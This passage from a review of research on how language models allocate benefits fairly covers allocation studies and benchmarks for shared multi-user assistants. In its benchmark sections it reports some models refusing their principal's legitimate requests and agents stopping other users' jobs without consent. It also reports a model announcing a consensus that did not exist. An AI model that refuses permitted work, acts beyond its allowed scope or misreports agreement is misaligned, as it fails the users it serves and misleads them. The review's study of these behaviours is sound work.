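| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 39% | 14% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 26% | 14% | 7% |

The models reached the largest total more often than people did, but they differed more from people in how often they divided benefits equally. On one problem, 32.6% of people chose the exactly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

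The models also didn't all aim for the largest total on that problem. The most common answer from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the three recipients 48, 60 and 52. Llama 3's most common answer gave them 48, 20 and 97. Llama 3's division has a slightly larger total, 165 against 160, but the other has a much larger product and gives the worst-off person 48 instead of 20. When the prompt asked for fairness, GPT-4o and Claude often accepted a slightly smaller total for a more even division.

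Equal divisions usually waste something in these problems, so a model could have a good reason to avoid them. That reason doesn't apply in one problem that includes money. A, B and C can each receive one good, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them respectively, and there are five units of money to hand out. Giving the money to B brings everyone's utility to 45. Giving it to C instead makes the division envy-free, because C values A's good at 50. Both divisions are Pareto efficient.

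In that problem, 55% of people chose the equal division, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama 3's. Only 6% to 16% of each model's answers chose the largest total, which would give C two of the goods and leave A with at most the five units of money. Most answers from GPT-4o, Claude and Llama 3 were efficient divisions that met none of the other standards.

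### "Acceptable by all"

Hosseini and Khanna also replaced the request for a fair division with a request for one that was "acceptable by all", for the "most desirable" one, or simply for an allocation. In all three versions, every model defaulted to the division with the largest total benefit. The shift toward that division was statistically weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the prompt asked for one acceptable by all.

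In ordinary language, "acceptable by all" comes close to a unanimity rule. Even if each person had a veto, the largest total would be allowed in the two-person example, since 80 and 40 are both better than nothing. The largest total is much harder to defend as acceptable to all in the problem with money, where A may get nothing. Someone who told one of these models to find a plan everybody could accept might therefore have received the plan a utilitarian would choose, perhaps without noticing.

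### Larger problems

Ten hand-made problems could be unusual. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on randomly generated problems, using 200 for each setting. The problems typically had five people and 15 goods. They compared the models with an ordinary algorithm that maximises the Nash product.

With so many goods, complete freedom from envy is often impossible, so the researchers focused on a weaker standard, *envy-free up to one good*. Under this standard, a person may envy someone else's share only if removing one good from that share would end the envy. A division that falls short gets a partial score. A score of 35% means someone values their own share at only 35% of what another share would be worth to them without its best good.

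| | Total, as a share of the largest possible | Envy-freeness up to one good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Nash product | 86% | 100% |

The models were asked for a fair division, but their divisions left a lot of envy. Maximizing the Nash product also left some envy, but it always met the weaker standard, and it reduced the total by another 6 to 8 points. Many people would consider that a good tradeoff. Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, uses this algorithm.

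When some people's values were larger overall than others', the models kept the total high, but their scores for avoiding envy fell quickly as the difference grew. They evidently treated the stated numbers as comparable between people, an assumption needed to maximize the sum of people's values but not the product. If a shared assistant did the same, a user could get more by stating larger numbers.

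Cookson and colleagues also used 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, where each person has the same 1,000 points to spread over the goods. The models produced less envy on these problems. Equal totals can't fully explain this, because the models also did better on the real problems than on random ones with equal totals.

### Choosing from a list

The trip is a different kind of task because the assistant chooses among four finished plans. Hosseini and Khanna also tested this kind of choice, giving the models four or five possible divisions for each of five problems. Most of the options were the divisions people had proposed most often.

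GPT-4o now chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one. On the problem where GPT-4o had come up with the equal division once in 100 attempts, both models chose it more than 80% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never chose it, and Gemini most often chose the division with the largest total.

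The result was similar when every option was unequal. In one list of options, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 points. GPT-4o chose the option with the smallest gap in 89% of its answers, and Claude did so in 73%. Gemini chose the option with the largest gap, which also had the largest total, in 93% of its answers, and Llama 3 did so in 73%.

This makes GPT-4o and Claude look closer to human judgments, but they may have favored equality too strongly. In the two-person example, which was one of the five problems, both models usually chose 35 for each person, although three of the other four options were better for both. No reasonable rule for combining people's interests would select the equal option here. Someone who cares about equality can accept a loss to one person for another's sake, but choosing 35 each helps neither person.

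Newer models also leaned towards equality in a medical test, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 208 cases, each with two defensible courses of action. When justice conflicted with another value, such as the patient's autonomy, the models chose justice between 57% and 70% of the time. The researchers classified most of those choices as equal distribution of resources.

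But that label covers concerns about whether an expensive therapy takes too much of a limited budget. A utilitarian could refuse the therapy for the same reason, since the money might help more people elsewhere. The cases also don't state the size of each person's benefit, so they can't show how much total benefit a model would give up for equality.

### A preference or a failed search?

If a model never proposes an equal division, it may not prefer one, or it may be unable to find one. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn that researchers who assume perfect maximisation can mistake reasoning errors for preferences.

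The division with the largest total is easy to find, because you can go through the goods one at a time and give each to whoever values it most. Finding an equal division usually requires searching through combinations, and three people and six goods allow 4⁶ = 4,096 of them if some goods may go unused. Hosseini and Khanna read the models' explanations and found that the models often handed out goods one by one to people who valued them highly. The explanations also contained wrong comparisons and misused definitions.

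The best evidence comes from prompts that named the goal outright. These are the results for the two-person example:

| | Found the equal division when told to | Found the largest total when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 99% |

Three goods can be divided between two people in only 27 ways, counting those that leave goods unused, yet the models failed to find the equal division. Their failure to propose it when asked for a fair division is therefore weak evidence of what they favour. GPT-4o and Claude usually picked equality from a list, so they probably failed to find the equal division rather than rejected it. A failed search doesn't explain why Gemini and Llama 3 picked divisions with large totals from a list, since the options were already in front of them.

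Failed search is also a weaker explanation for the results of Cookson and colleagues. They told the models to return only the allocation, with no reasoning, but the models didn't need to search the about 30 billion ways to divide 15 goods among five people. If people take turns picking their favourite remaining good, the result is always envy-free up to one good, so this procedure would have scored 100%. It is about as simple as giving each good to the person who values it most.

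Cookson and colleagues also asked directly for a division that was envy-free up to one good. This helped, but the scores still fell as people's values became more unequal. When they restated the task as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed steady. Both models could evidently do better than they had with the fairness wording, so something about that wording had shifted their answers towards the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers favoured the total in both versions.

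A developer can respond to both problems by having the model estimate what each user wants and using ordinary software to find the division that a chosen rule recommends. The model then doesn't have to search for the division itself, and the developer has to choose the rule openly.

### Unequal without being efficient

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* that an assistant that gives most of the benefit to a few recipients doesn't always produce a large total benefit. They had 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, hand out tasks to 12 smaller language models. Each of the 63 simulations had 50 questions from tests of mathematics or factual reasoning, and a question that one recipient failed could go to another.

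The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers relative to their cost, and fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A fairness score of 1 means everyone receives the same number of tasks. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by fairness.

| Who hands out the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (ranked first) | 0.59 | 54 |
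| GPT-5-High (ranked last) | 0.42 | 44 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| Simple rule favouring the best performers | 0.25 | 122 |
| Simple rule favouring whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and none scored above 70. A competent utilitarian would have come much closer to 122, although Shi and colleagues describe most of the models as strongly utilitarian. The models that did badly relied more on each recipient's initial ratings and less on its later performance. Their allocations were unequal partly because they misjudged which recipients were good at the work.

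The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which could see only the last three rounds, while the simple rules used each recipient's running record. The recipients were also software with no apparent interest in getting more work, so counting tasks as welfare is hard to justify. The test is better evidence about how models manage a team than about how they weigh one person's welfare against another's.

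### Judging a share of one's own

A newer study, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It found that models are stricter than people about envy, but the models were judging their own shares. Each prompt told the model that it was one of four pirates who had found ten items, gave its values for them and described its share. The model then said whether the share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers compared each model's 1,500 answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same problems.

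Some shares met stricter standards than others. A *proportional* share is worth at least a quarter of what all the items are worth to the recipient. A *maximin share* is worth at least as much as the recipient could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and receiving the worst one. The table shows how often people and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, judged each kind of share fair.

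| What the division guarantees | People | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 100% |
| Proportional | 66% | 47% |
| Envy-free up to one good | 39% | 4% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 1% |

People's answers varied by degree, while GPT-5.6-Terra came close to applying a fixed rule. Several other models showed a similar pattern, but DeepSeek-70B accepted the weaker guarantees about as often as people did.

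The models were also less generous. When a swap would have helped both pirates, people made it 47.5% of the time and the models made it 80% to 85% of the time. When a swap would have helped only the other pirate, people made it 17% of the time and most models never did. People may have been generous because the treasure was imaginary, or careless about the numbers, and either would explain some of the gap.

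Han and colleagues point out that a completely envy-free division often doesn't exist, and that an agent that insists on one may reject a deal its user would have accepted. If C's agent rejected every plan that fell short of a strict standard, C might end up travelling separately.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less once we separate making a division, selecting one and judging one.

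| Task | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making a division for others | Hosseini and Khanna; Cookson and colleagues | Large totals, few equal divisions, and often a lot of envy |
| Selecting a division for others | Hosseini and Khanna | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly choose equality; Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 don't |
| Judging one's own share | Han and colleagues | Many models accept little except envy-free shares |

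A division with a large total often gives one person much more than another, and a strict recipient would object to it. So a model could choose a division that creates envy among other people, but reject the same division as a recipient. This would be inconsistent in a person who claimed to follow one principle, but none of these studies gave the same model the same divisions in both roles. Han and colleagues call for tests with impartial observers.

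The difference may also come from the models' age. The results for making and selecting divisions with stated values come from models released in 2024. GPT-5.6-Terra is much newer, but Han and colleagues tested it only as a recipient. It may be far better than GPT-4o at finding equal divisions and, if so, might propose them more often. The older results are therefore poor evidence that a current assistant would maximise the total.

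Selecting is the closest of the three tasks to booking the trip. In Moore and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 also had to select, and it mostly chose the product's proposal, which was usually the more even one. If models still behave this way, an assistant given P, Q, R and S would probably not choose P. But a real assistant might do all three tasks for a single booking by making several plans, predicting which of them each colleague would accept, and selecting one. If it makes only plans with a large total, S won't be among them, so the assistant can't select S even if it prefers equality at the last step.

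### How easily the answers move

If a model had a settled view about how to weigh total benefit against the worst-off, researchers could measure it with a few well-chosen questions. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried this with GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. They used a family of rules like the one that runs from the sum to maximin, but applied to losses. The badness of an outcome is

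M = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + w_N s_Nᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the loss to group *i* and wᵢ is its weight. At p = 1, the rule minimises the weighted sum of the losses. As p grows without limit, only the largest loss matters.

Each question narrows the range of possible values for p. Suppose three equally weighted groups would lose 24, 3 and 3 under one option and 12 each under another. The uneven option has the smaller total loss and is better for any p below about 1.45. If a model chooses it, the model's p must be below that value, and the next question can test a lower one. The method needed ten questions or fewer on average.

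The method did not recover one stable value of p, because the answers depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models appeared roughly utilitarian when the researchers started at p = 1. When the researchers started from the rule that considers only the largest loss, the models tended to appear more egalitarian. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models were anchoring on the early questions or trying to please the person asking.

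Small changes in presentation can matter just as much. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the answer in a fixed format without letting the model respond freely first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common division changed in seven of the ten problems and GPT-4o's in three. The format listed the goods and asked who should get each one, which probably encouraged the models to give each good to whoever valued it most. Cookson and colleagues used a similar format, which may account for some of the large totals in their results. With Hosseini and Khanna's fixed format, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave one division 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after they changed the order of the goods.

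By contrast, changing the story often made little difference. Cookson and colleagues got nearly the same results whether siblings were dividing heirlooms or company teams were dividing machines, though each story was only a line long. In the medical cases, who made the decision seemed to matter more. The GPT models' odds of choosing the action that respected autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues couldn't reliably measure the same effect for justice, because nearly all the cases about justice involved committees.

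Telling a model which values to hold had limited success. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it found the equal division in about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse. Han and colleagues told models that they were generous or selfish, but neither description shifted their judgments consistently in one direction. A worked example sometimes helped more. After seeing one that listed the possible fair and efficient divisions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the equal division in 44% of its answers to one problem, but still in none of its answers to another.

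Pressure had a clearer effect in the simulations with tasks. Shi and colleagues threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality or offered them rewards for equality. Both raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to fairness as a value had a smaller effect. When the researchers limited the models to one sentence of reasoning, fairness fell, from 0.59 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-V3. A company that shortens its assistant's reasoning to save money could therefore change how the assistant treats its users.

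How the question is asked also affects whether people and models approve of a share. In the study with pirates, people approved of the share in 73% of answers when asked whether it was acceptable, but in only 31% when asked whether to swap. GPT-5.6-Terra's approval fell only from 30% to 26%. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered approval across the models, though by less in the advanced reasoning models.

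Han and colleagues also tried to make two smaller models answer more like people by training them on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, mainly by repeating the most common human answer, but got no better at telling fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3 lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the questions about swapping. The researchers blame the small amount of data. More data might help, but people disagreed about many of these shares, so a model that gives everyone the same answer would still be wrong about some of its users.

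## How a shared assistant handles conflicting requests

In the tests above, the model divided benefits among people who had not asked it for anything. Users of a shared assistant make their own requests, which often conflict. Several studies from 2026 test models in this situation, but most give the model a rule for settling the conflict. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model can follow that rule but poor evidence of which rule it would choose for A, B and C.

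### Rank, permission and a time that suits everyone

Yang and colleagues released Muses-Bench in April 2026 and have since extended it to 26 models. Each simulated user has a job, an authority level and some private information, such as a calendar. The users write to the assistant in separate private sessions. The assistant reads all the messages together, then decides what to tell each user and what to post where others can see it. The benchmark has three tasks, each with its own rule.

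| Task | Built-in rule | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | In a conflict, the user with more authority wins | Accepting the right requests and carrying them out |
| Guarding information | Only the people on a list may see it | Telling everyone on the list who asks, and nobody else |
| Arranging a meeting | The time must suit every required attendee | Settling on such a time |

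Only the first task uses rank. In the second, access depends on who is on the list, so a junior employee may be allowed to see a document when a director is not.

The third task uses a unanimity rule. A busy required attendee rules out a time, even if it is convenient for everyone else, but a busy optional attendee does not. If several times work for all required attendees, choosing any of them counts as a success. The success rate therefore doesn't settle which of those times to choose, just as C's veto doesn't settle the choice among Q, R and S.

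The table below shows results for four of the strongest models. The score in the first column falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
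| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

These models are good at applying rank but less good at serving everyone entitled to an answer. GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but failed to give about 40% of authorised users what they asked for.

One user's behaviour can also affect how well the assistant serves another. When GPT-5.2 dealt with several people at once, some of whom were trying to obtain the secret, it served 60% of authorised users. When Yang and colleagues reran the same cases with one person at a time, it served 99.5%.

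Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, 80.1%. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when everyone stated their availability at the start and 75.0% when the assistant had to ask for some of it. Success also fell as groups grew from two people to twenty, as we would expect when any required attendee can block a time.

The models could usually apply the rule and find a time that suited everyone. Their main difficulty was keeping track of what several people had separately told them, which they often failed to do. When Yang and colleagues kept the same participants and calendars but had a single organiser answer for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models they tested this way. GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94% when it had all the information from the start.

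In one case, Llama 3 70B, a much older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Four agreed, Oliver offered a later time, and Rupert said 10:30 was impossible because of system maintenance. The model announced a consensus and scheduled the meeting for 10:30. A shared assistant that made the same mistake with the trip could fail to register C's veto, book P, and tell C that everyone had accepted it.

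### How much conflict itself costs

GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the conditions in users' instructions when the instructions were compatible, and 86.8% when they conflicted. The rate fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 92.4% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Yang and colleagues ran a control on four other models that suggests an explanation for these drops other than conflict. They gave each model requests from the same cases, one user at a time. For the conflicting cases, they used only the requests of the users with the most authority.

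| Model | Compatible: all users | Compatible: one user alone | Conflicting: all users | Conflicting: top-ranked user alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

When requests conflicted, removing the other users helped the two weaker models but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Even with one user and no conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 21 and 9 points lower on requests from the conflicting cases than on requests from the compatible ones, apparently because the instructions in the conflicting cases were harder for them. The same may be true for GPT-5.6-Sol, so its 7.4-point drop is an unreliable measure of how badly it handles disagreement.

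In another control, Yang and colleagues tested whether models infer authority from job titles. They gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title, often an intern, and told the model that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models did about as well as before. If A is a director and C is an intern, some assistants may therefore favour A even when the three are meant to have equal standing.

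Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks all test compliance with stated rules. None of the tasks requires a model to weigh a large gain for one user against a small loss for another of equal standing.

### One coordinator or one agent each

Instead of sharing an assistant, A, B and C could each have their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios, using up to five models. A *coordinator* is one agent that serves every user. In a *team*, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. The scenarios come from four environments, three of which make up the benchmark MAMUBench. In each environment, the users need the same limited resource. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

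| What the users share | Score | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of the changes that make the release, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients who get an appointment in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |
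| A group order or booking | Orders that honour one person's special request | 88% | 44% |

The clinic figures are for scenarios in which facts about a patient arrive over several calls. Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse as a team than as a coordinator in every environment. On the computing budget, for example, it scored 12% as a team and 32% as a coordinator.

Teams failed for several reasons. On the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders, an agent could place the order before reading its messages. In at least 94% of completed orders, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model.

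The comparison also slightly favours the coordinator. It received every user's request directly, so it didn't depend on messages between agents, and the researchers selected clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well. Teams improved a lot with better instructions. After the researchers told the clinic's agents to try harder to find a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95% of cases across all the clinic scenarios. The coordinator, which didn't get these instructions, succeeded in 84%.

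The results therefore support sharing one assistant over using a group of agents with little guidance. Whether the coordinator treated its users fairly is a separate question, and the answer depends on which outcomes raise each score.

### A score based on total value

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers named Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure use), but their jobs need 288 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for an executive meeting on Monday. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones add less. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks. Rosa's job has two stages, and she says it can wait until Friday.

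The researchers gave every job points. Each of Nadia's and Omar's jobs is worth 0.4 points and needs 1.8 million tokens, or about 0.22 points per million. Rosa's two stages are worth 24 points and need 90 million tokens, or about 0.27 points per million. Viktor's experiments start at about 0.48 points per million and fall to 0.03. On these figures alone, Rosa's job is a better use of tokens than Nadia's, even though Rosa doesn't mind waiting. The researchers therefore multiplied each user's points by a priority weight.

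The score is a weighted utilitarian sum, and a plan that gives Omar nothing can get a perfect score. Someone outside the group chose the weights. The agents never see the points or the weights, so they have to infer priorities from what the users say.

The coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", which isn't a clear request to maximise the total. If the coordinator split the tokens evenly, each user would get 25 million, enough to finish 13 of Nadia's jobs, 4 of Viktor's and 13 of Omar's, but not both stages of Rosa's. A coordinator that gave everyone a share might score badly while following its instructions. Some of the gap between Opus 5's 64% and the best possible total could come from sharing tokens this way, and some from poor planning.

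Paliskara and colleagues also added a leader to the teams and told it to put the budget where it would do the most good per token, not to start from equal shares. With a further instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But the coordinator never received these instructions, so the comparison changes the rule as well as the group's structure. A fairer test would give both the same rule.

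A score based on the total can also reward behaviour that users would resent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, although they would count as failures under a rule that requires consent.

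### Measuring evenness

To see how evenly the agents spread the benefits, Paliskara and colleagues used the Jain index, which computer scientists developed for shared networks and computers. If x₁ to x_N are the users' results, the index is

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)² / (N × (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)).

It equals 1 when everyone gets the same result and 1/N when one of N users gets everything (0.25 for four users). For the gains from the trip, it is 0.76 for Q, 0.96 for R and 1 for S.

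In the budget scenarios with four users, Opus 5 spread the results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did. But like the fairness ratio in GroupTravelBench, the index doesn't account for how well off people are or how much total value an increase in evenness is worth. The analysis also excludes runs in which nobody achieved anything, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

### Urgent needs and special requests

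The clinic's calendar is full, so the agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment. The case counts as a success only if the agent books the urgent patient before the deadline and finds the displaced patient another appointment.

This score reflects a judgment about whose claim is stronger. The patient with the routine appointment can't veto a move, but must still get an appointment. Comparing complaints one by one would give a similar result, since a later check-up is usually a much smaller loss than late treatment. The score's result could differ from a utilitarian sum if many routine patients had to move for one urgent patient, but each booking normally displaces only one person.

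In 75% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed an urgent patient whose facts were all available in one call, it had booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. An agent that treated existing bookings as protected by a veto would do the same, but the agents may just have been following ordinary scheduling habits. Either way, the improvement with clearer instructions suggests that they could move appointments but hesitated to do so.

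In one group-order scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has written to his assistant that he loves a certified gluten-free brisket plate but doesn't want a tight group budget spent on it. Two cheaper side dishes are enough for him, and he would like the others to eat properly first. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90.

The order counts as a success only if it follows this request, so an assistant that chose the brisket to help Darius enjoy his meal as much as the others enjoyed theirs would fail. Maximin might well recommend the brisket if his utility depended only on how much he liked the food, but the assistant is scored on whether it lets Darius decide what to give up. Similarly, an assistant might book Q if C said that the others should have the trip they wanted, even though R gives C more.

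The coordinators honoured the special request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, while the teams did so in 44% and 37%. Much of this gap came from agents that ordered too early. When the software refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without that change. Even when the agent that placed the order had seen the request, the order met it only 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

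A high score on this task is a good sign for someone in C's position, whose wishes are easy to overlook, but it doesn't show how an assistant would weigh one person's request against the others' requests. Darius's request makes things easier for the other three, while some requests, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, are more demanding. The score gives the same credit for honouring either kind and doesn't measure the burden on the others.

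### Loyalty to one side

An agent that works for only one user can have a duty to favour that user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (June 2026) tests this with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 tasks. In one task, an agent is selling a car for someone who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and a buyer tries to find out the lowest price. The agent should keep the $12,000 figure from the buyer but still help the seller with ordinary requests, such as summarising their notes.

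Nine of the 13 models failed their principal in no more than about 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75% of cases, mainly because they refused the principal's own legitimate requests. The remaining model was in between.

A shared assistant has a different duty towards information such as the lowest price a seller would accept. That price is the seller's fallback, and an assistant that uses the Nash product needs to know every user's fallback to calculate the gains. It may have to use C's fallback to choose a plan without revealing that fallback to A. A model that does well on PrincipalBench may be good at keeping C's fallback private, but its score isn't evidence that it would give A, B and C equal weight.

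### Choosing a rule for each group

The benchmarks so far use one rule per task. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) let a language model pick a different rule for each group. Their system recommends a restaurant to five people who have each rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. It first works out what each of six strategies would recommend, including summing the ratings, maximin, taking turns to choose, and picking the restaurant with the highest rating from any one person.

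The researchers had trained a small model on 890 judgments from an earlier survey, in which people rated recommendations for fairness, satisfaction and likely agreement. The model now predicts how people would rate each strategy's recommendation, and the system uses the strategy with the best predicted ratings. The choice of rule therefore depends on the pattern of tastes in the group:

| Group | Strategies the model picked for four groups of each kind |
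|---|---|
| Everyone has similar tastes | Highest single rating (twice), sum, maximin |
| Everyone has different tastes | Sum (twice), taking turns, most ratings above a threshold |
| One person differs from the rest | Sum (twice), taking turns (twice) |
| Two camps | Sum, taking turns, maximin, majority |

The model picked the highest single rating only for groups with similar tastes, which makes sense because one person's favourite will probably suit the others too. For groups with a lone dissenter, it used either summing the ratings, which can easily outvote that person, or taking turns, which gives everyone a say. It used the widest range of strategies for groups with two camps. When the researchers ran 40 more groups, it used all six strategies for those with two camps, most often taking turns.

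Next, 284 people rated the recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3. Each person saw recommendations from only one strategy, or only the model's own choices, for one group of each kind.

| Strategy | Fair to all members | Members will be satisfied | Members will agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choice for each group | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
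| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's choices ranked first for fairness and agreement and a close second for satisfaction. But the leading strategies differed little, and strategy had no statistically significant overall effect on fairness. The kind of group mattered much more than the strategy. The model's advantage was clearest in groups with two camps, where participants rated its choices as significantly fairer than those produced by the sum.

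The participants, like the people whose answers trained the model, were judging fictitious groups from outside and had to guess whether members would be satisfied. A real dissenter who didn't get the restaurant they wanted might judge the same recommendation more harshly. The study also used only 16 groups, and its strategies included neither a veto nor the Nash product.

Adapting the rule also weakens the case for letting C lose occasionally, which was partly that C could accept a rule before knowing who would lose under it. If the assistant picks the rule only after seeing everyone's preferences, the users can't work out in advance how it will treat them. They could still agree to let a model make that choice, but they would be relying on its predictions of what outsiders find fair.

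### Two users and two rules

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studies a situation closer to the trip problem. Two people each rate five options, and a model must recommend one option for both. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the highest total rating differs from the maximin option. Half of these cases use random ratings from 0 to 10, and half use real film ratings of up to five stars. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

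Du used three versions of the prompt. The first just asked for a recommendation. The second let the model decide how to combine the ratings. The third told it not to make that decision itself and to ask the user when reasonable methods gave different results. The table shows how often the models recommended the option with the largest total in the first two versions. Almost all their other recommendations were the maximin option.

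| Model | Plain request: random ratings | Plain request: film ratings | Model may decide: random ratings | Model may decide: film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 56% | 79% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 27% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 61% | 81% | 86% |

The models don't share a rule. Only GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to following one consistently, and only in one of the four columns. Its choices look utilitarian with random ratings but are almost evenly split with film ratings. The film ratings differed in both scale and spread, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

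When Du named the rule, the three models found the right option in all 1,500 attempts, so inability to apply the rules doesn't explain these results. The models from 2024, by contrast, usually failed to find an equal division even when told to look for one. The three models' choices were still somewhat unstable. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

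After a plain request, the models made a recommendation at least 93% of the time without first asking how to settle the conflict. When the user had reserved that decision for themselves, the models almost never chose, and instead explained which option each method would lead to and asked which method to use. Even then, they usually made a recommendation if both people had the same favourite, so they weren't refusing to help in general.

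Asking is sensible, but it matters whom the assistant asks. In Du's illustrated case, the ratings belong to "You" and "Other". One option is worth 1 to you and 9 to the other person, while another is worth 4 to each of you. A user who sees these numbers and has to choose between "the largest total" and "the best result for the worse-off person" is in effect choosing between 1 and 4 points for themselves. A shared assistant would have to ask both people, and they could disagree about the rule for the same reason they disagree about the options. They are more likely to agree if asked before they know how the rule will affect them.

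Du didn't test the Nash product. If a rating of 0 is the fallback, the product would pick the equal option in the illustrated case, because 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9. It can also pick an option that neither the sum nor maximin would. With ratings of (10, 3), (8, 4) and (5, 5), the sum picks the first option, with 13, maximin picks the last, and the product picks the second, with 32 against 30 and 25. A model that chose the second option would count as following neither rule. The users also had no fallback that they could insist on, so the experiment can't show whether a model would respect a veto.

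### A direct test

A test of how assistants weigh equal users needs options on which the sum, a veto, the product and maximin all disagree. The four trip plans meet this condition. A single choice could still mislead, because a model might pick S just because it notices three equal numbers, or R because it lies between the extremes. The changes to C's fallback from the earlier examples help to separate the rules:

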